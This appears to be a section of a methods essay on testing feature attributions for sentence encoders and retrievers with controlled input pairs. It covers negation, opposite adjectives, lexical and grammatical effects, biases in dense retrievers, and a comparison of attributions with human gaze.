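Researchers often use attributions to draw general conclusions about an encoder, for example that it ignores negation or relies mainly on nouns. Such a conclusion implies that the score will respond in a certain way to a particular change in the input. To test it, one can write pairs of texts that differ only in that respect and run the encoder on them. The scores don't depend on any attribution method, so if they contradict the conclusion, either the attributions were wrong or researchers read too much into them.

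### Negation

Möller and colleagues took 87 sentences with a simple "not" from the STS test set, paired each with the same sentence without the word, and added up the attributions to "not". They expected negative totals, because the word reverses the meaning. Only about 16% of the totals were negative in the unmodified MPNet encoder, and 9% in the exact version, which they had adjusted so that its matrices add up to the score. In 90% of cases, "not" accounted for less than 8% of the prediction in the unmodified encoder and less than 14% in the exact one. They concluded from these small attributions that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation.

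But deleting "not" from one of these pairs makes the two sentences identical, and identical sentences have a cosine of 1, the highest possible. So "not" lowered the score, or at best left it unchanged, in all 87 pairs. Each pair's score measures this effect directly, so if a pair scores 0.75, the word lowered the score by 0.25. The attributions may still be correct, because they measure contributions relative to padding, and the layer-9 vector at "not" also contains context that matches the other sentence. However, a positive total for "not" doesn't mean the word raised the similarity, and a small total doesn't mean it had little effect.

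Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used scores in this way on a larger scale. A program negated sentences from the STS training set, and Cao compared each original with its negated version and with the sentence it is paired with in STS. The test covered eight recent embedding models, with the MPNet encoder as one of two baselines. Similarities between a sentence and its negation were between 0.6 and 1.

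Some of the models give even unrelated sentences similarities above 0.6, so the comparison with the partner sentences is more informative than these values alone. When people had rated the partner below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negated version was closer to the original than the partner was in 99% of cases. This fell to 52% for partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and to about 23% for partners rated above 0.8. Adding "not" thus lowers the models' similarity scores about as much as replacing a sentence with one that people consider roughly equivalent.

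So "ignore" is too strong a word, because "not" does have a small effect on the score. Cao also gave more weight to the embedding entries that best separated paraphrases from negations, and the models became significantly better at negation tasks although the encoders had not changed. The embeddings must therefore contain information about negation that the ordinary cosine gives little weight to. The human ratings may be partly responsible, since Cao describes them as mainly reflecting topic. Fine-tuning on such ratings, as with the exact version, does little to train an encoder to separate a sentence from its negation.

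*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a version of the same MPNet encoder fine-tuned to separate paraphrases from negated sentences. Comparing this version with the original can test the attributions themselves. If the fine-tuned encoder gives the 87 pairs lower scores, a faithful method should attribute most of the drop to "not" or to the words it negates.

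### Opposite adjectives and word choice

Möller and colleagues also built sentence pairs from 23 adjective triplets, each with an anchor, a synonym and an opposite. For example, they paired "This house is beautiful" with "This house is pretty" and with "This house is ugly". The cells for opposite adjectives generally had lower values than those for synonyms, but rarely negative ones. Four of the opposite pairs appear twice with the order reversed (beautiful and ugly, for instance, are each the anchor of one triplet), so the triplets contain only 19 different pairs of opposites.

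"Beautiful" and "ugly" are opposites, but both describe how something looks, so "This house is ugly" is much closer to "This house is beautiful" than "The train left at noon" is. A small positive attribution between the two words may therefore describe the encoder correctly, and the sign alone can't show whether the attribution is faithful.

A better check with this design is to subtract the matrix for the opposites from the matrix for the synonyms. In the exact version, the cells of each matrix add up to its score, so the cells of the result add up to the difference between the two scores. Only the adjective changed, so most of this difference should be in its column. If much of it is in the column for "house", either the division of the score among cells is misleading or earlier layers had already spread the adjective's meaning to other positions.

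To study word choice, Möller and colleagues began with a controlled example that uses only scores. They inserted the same place name into "A puppy was born in X" and "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?" The unmodified encoder gave the pair a score above 0.3 with Auckland, Cambodia or Granville, but 0.19 with Europe and 0.13 with the USA. The two sentences are equally unrelated in every case, so the place name itself must cause the difference.

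They then looked for such effects in 148,315 pairs of questions from Quora. Whenever both questions contained the same token, they recorded the value of its cell in the layer-8 matrix. They then ranked tokens that appeared at least 30 times by average attribution. Some place names, such as Kerala and Pune, ranked near the top, as did words for emotions. The rankings from the exact and unmodified encoders had a correlation of 0.81 but differed on numbers. The token "2500" had the highest average in the exact version, at 0.399, while the highest-ranked number in the unmodified encoder came 91st.

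Möller and colleagues conclude that lexical effects are strong and consistent. The high correlation only weakly supports the attributions, because both encoders began from the same pretrained model and were explained with the same method. The averages also mix the effect of a word with the effect of its surroundings. A question containing "boredom" is probably about boredom, but one containing "people" could be about almost anything, so "boredom" could rank higher even if the encoder had no preference for particular words. The place-name template removes this problem. Correlating its scores for several hundred of the ranked words with their average attributions would show how much of the ranking reflects the words themselves.

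### Parts of speech and grammatical roles

In the first study of integrated Jacobians, Möller and colleagues found that nouns and verbs dominated the highest attributions. Vasileiou and Eberle found a similar pattern when they applied BiLRP to all 1,379 pairs in the STS test set. In SBERT, the most relevant token pairs were noun-noun, noun-separator, and noun-verb. They suggest thinking of similarity as a "bag of interactions" between a few kinds of words.

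Both results depend on how common each kind of word is. Vasileiou and Eberle added up the relevance for each combination of word kinds, and Möller and colleagues counted the combinations among the largest cells. If 40% of the words in each sentence are nouns, 16% of all cells join two nouns, so noun pairs would look important even in a random matrix. Dividing each combination's share of the relevance, or of the largest cells, by its share of all cells would correct for this.

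The correction is easy to estimate for grammatical roles. Möller and colleagues (2024) found that about 7% of the top tenth of attributions joined the subject of one sentence to the subject of the other. Suppose each sentence has ten words, one of which is its subject. Each pair of sentences then has 100 attributions, ten of them in the top tenth, and 7% of ten is an average of 0.7 per pair. The single subject–subject attribution would therefore be in the top tenth in about 70% of pairs, compared with 10% by chance. So subjects seem to stand out, although 7% sounds small.

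The most common combinations joined words with the same role, and the exact and unmodified encoders gave similar results for these. Their results differed for mixed roles, where the subject-predicate link was the most frequent mixed combination in the unmodified encoder but ranked only 14th overall in the exact one. A general claim about mixed roles would therefore need evidence from controlled sentences.

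Nikolaev and Padó (2023) used such sentences in *Representation Biases in Sentence Transformers*. As Möller and colleagues describe it, they generated sentence pairs with chosen words and structures, then used regression to estimate how much each property affected the score. A simple regression of this kind has the form

$$s=\beta_0+\sum_m \beta_m x_m+\text{error},$$

where $x_m$ is 1 if the two sentences share a property, such as the same subject, and 0 if they don't. The coefficient $\beta_m$ is then the average change in score when they share that property and the other listed properties stay the same.

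Möller and colleagues say that the frequent attributions to participants, such as subjects and objects, support extending Nikolaev and Padó's conclusions to natural text. This agreement is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. A regression on scores isn't affected by errors in an attribution method, but it covers only artificial sentences and the properties the researchers thought to vary. Attributions cover ordinary sentences but may divide the score incorrectly. However, the agreement concerns a broad tendency across many sentences, so it provides little evidence about whether a particular cell is right.

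The evidence on separator markers is less consistent. Vasileiou and Eberle found that the link between the two separators was the most relevant combination in BERT with average pooling. It was much weaker in SBERT, which is fine-tuned for similarity. In Möller and colleagues' question pairs, identical markers received almost no attribution. These studies used different encoders, methods and layers, so both findings could be right. Encoding the BERT sentences without their separators would show how much the markers affect the scores.

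### What a few highlighted cells leave out

Programs that display attributions often highlight only the strongest links. In the matrices of Möller and colleagues, the largest 5% of cells add up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Two ten-word sentences give a matrix of 100 cells, so the top 5% is five cells. With a score of 0.8, the average sum of those five cells would be about 0.62, and the range within one standard deviation would be −0.45 to 1.68.

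Part of this spread may come from dividing by the score. If a pair scores 0.05 and its largest cells add up to 0.25, their sum is 500% of the score but differs from it by only 0.2. A few dissimilar pairs could therefore account for much of the standard deviation. Reporting the error in units of similarity, separately for high and low scores, would show how unreliable the top cells are in the cases users care about.

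Möller and colleagues needed 92% of the cells to bring the standard deviation below 2%, and they conclude that the encoder must use most of the tokens to predict accurately. This doesn't follow from the sums, because a matrix can contain many small positive and negative cells that cancel out even if the encoder needs only a few words. A sufficiency test that keeps only the highlighted words in both texts would check the conclusion directly.

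A display can also show what it omits by giving the sums of the hidden positive and negative cells. For example, a pair might score 0.8 with five highlighted links that add up to 1.1, while the hidden cells contribute +0.5 and −0.8. Someone who saw only the five links would think the encoder had found only matches.

### From heat maps of failed searches to controlled documents

Fayyaz and colleagues did more than most to test what their attributions suggested. They studied 60 DecompX heat maps of failed searches and noted what might have gone wrong in each search. They then used controlled pairs of documents to test the suspected biases on six retrievers: two versions each of Dragon and Contriever, plus RetroMAE and COCO-DR.

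The documents came from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which annotators marked relations between people, places and things. Fayyaz and colleagues turned each relation into a question, such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?", and chose passages where only one sentence contained both the subject of the question and the answer. They could then combine this evidence sentence with others from the passage to make two versions of a document. Each test used 250 questions.

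| Suspected problem | Failures, out of 60 | Difference between the documents | Which one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long document | 33 | Evidence sentence alone, or followed by other sentences | The evidence sentence alone |
| Missing answer | 19 | Opening sentence with or without the answer | With the answer for the Dragon models, without it for the original Contriever |
| Literal matching | 11 | Name in the query's short form or in a longer form | The form used in the query |
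| Repetition | 6 | Two further sentences with or without the name | The sentences with the name |
| Position | 2 | Evidence sentence at the start or later | At the start |

The failures add up to more than 60 because some had several problems. Another two concerned numbers, for which there was no controlled test.

The largest discrepancy is in position bias. It appeared in only 3% of the failures, yet all six retrievers preferred documents with the evidence at the start, and Fayyaz and colleagues rank it among the three most serious biases, along with the biases toward brevity and literal matching. Even a strong position bias can cause few failures if the relevant sentence usually comes early. A heat map also covers only the document's existing sentence order, so it can't show what the score would have been in another order.

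The heat maps also covered only failures. If the retrievers match names literally in successful searches too, finding literal matching in 11 failures doesn't establish that it caused them. The controlled pairs avoid this problem, although they isolate some properties better than others. Moving a sentence keeps all the same words, but replacing the evidence sentence with one that lacks the answer changes other words as well, and those changes might explain a difference in score.

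Fayyaz and colleagues report t-statistics, each of which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. In the test of literal matching, the t-statistic was 14.37 for the Contriever trained on search data and 16.62 for Dragon+. With 250 questions, these correspond to average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations. The preference was therefore consistent, but the t-statistic doesn't measure how many places a document would drop in search results.

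Combining the biases had a large effect. One document repeated the name from the question and continued with a sentence that didn't contain the answer. The other had the sentence with the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The six retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. The figure was 7.6% for ColBERT, which compares individual token vectors, and 8% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model. This test doesn't show how much each bias contributed.

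None of these results proves that the heat maps were faithful. The map with the two spellings of "esteban gomez" pointed to a real bias, but a person comparing the two texts might have guessed it without the map. To test the attributions, one could also compute matrices for the controlled pairs. When only the form of the name changes, the cells for the name should account for most of the difference in score.

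Yüksel concluded from attributions that a retriever relied more on the titles of biomedical papers after retraining. This conclusion needs a similar test because the titles always came first. Given the bias towards early text, the retrained model might instead give more weight to whatever is at the start. Encoding each paper with the title at the start, with the title at the end, and with another sentence in place of the title would distinguish between the two explanations.

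### Attributions and human gaze

Another way to check attributions is to compare them with human behavior. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) compared them with eye movements in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, using CLIP models and the materials of an experiment by Altmann and Kamide (1999). In that experiment, people looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and several toys while they listened to a sentence. After "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before anyone had mentioned it, but they had no such preference after "The boy will move", because he could move any of the objects.

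Shankar and colleagues applied integrated Jacobians to 18 such pictures, each with two captions. They set negative attributions to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and measured how much more attribution the target object received than the average of the other objects. Before the caption named the object, this preference was 0.27 higher with a verb like "eat" than with a verb like "move", averaged over four models. Once the caption named the object, the difference was 0.03. A comparison using only the text encoder and object labels showed a weak, statistically non-significant effect in the same direction.

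Shankar and colleagues wanted to predict where people look, and the result is promising for that purpose. But like agreement with human word matches, it isn't evidence that the attributions are faithful, because a program that simply looked up which objects people eat would also highlight the cake.

Some choices in the study also favour a match with people. Shankar and colleagues tried several ways of normalising the attributions and used the one that worked best. They also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target object negative attributions as early as the verb, which they considered an artefact of the model or the software. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of gaze, but a test of faithfulness would have to check whether the attributions described that model correctly.

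The analysis encoded the complete caption once and then added up the attributions to its first few words, so later words could have affected the total. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so the vector at "eat" contains nothing about the later word "cake". But the attribution to "eat" can still depend on "cake", because the caption's embedding comes from the final position, where the model has processed both words. Encoding "The boy will eat" as a separate caption would remove this influence.

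One could then edit the picture to test the association between the verb and the object. If the model connects "eat" with the cake, replacing the cake with another toy should lower the score of "The boy will eat" more than that of "The boy will move". A faithful attribution should predict the size of that difference for each model, including the one Shankar and colleagues excluded.
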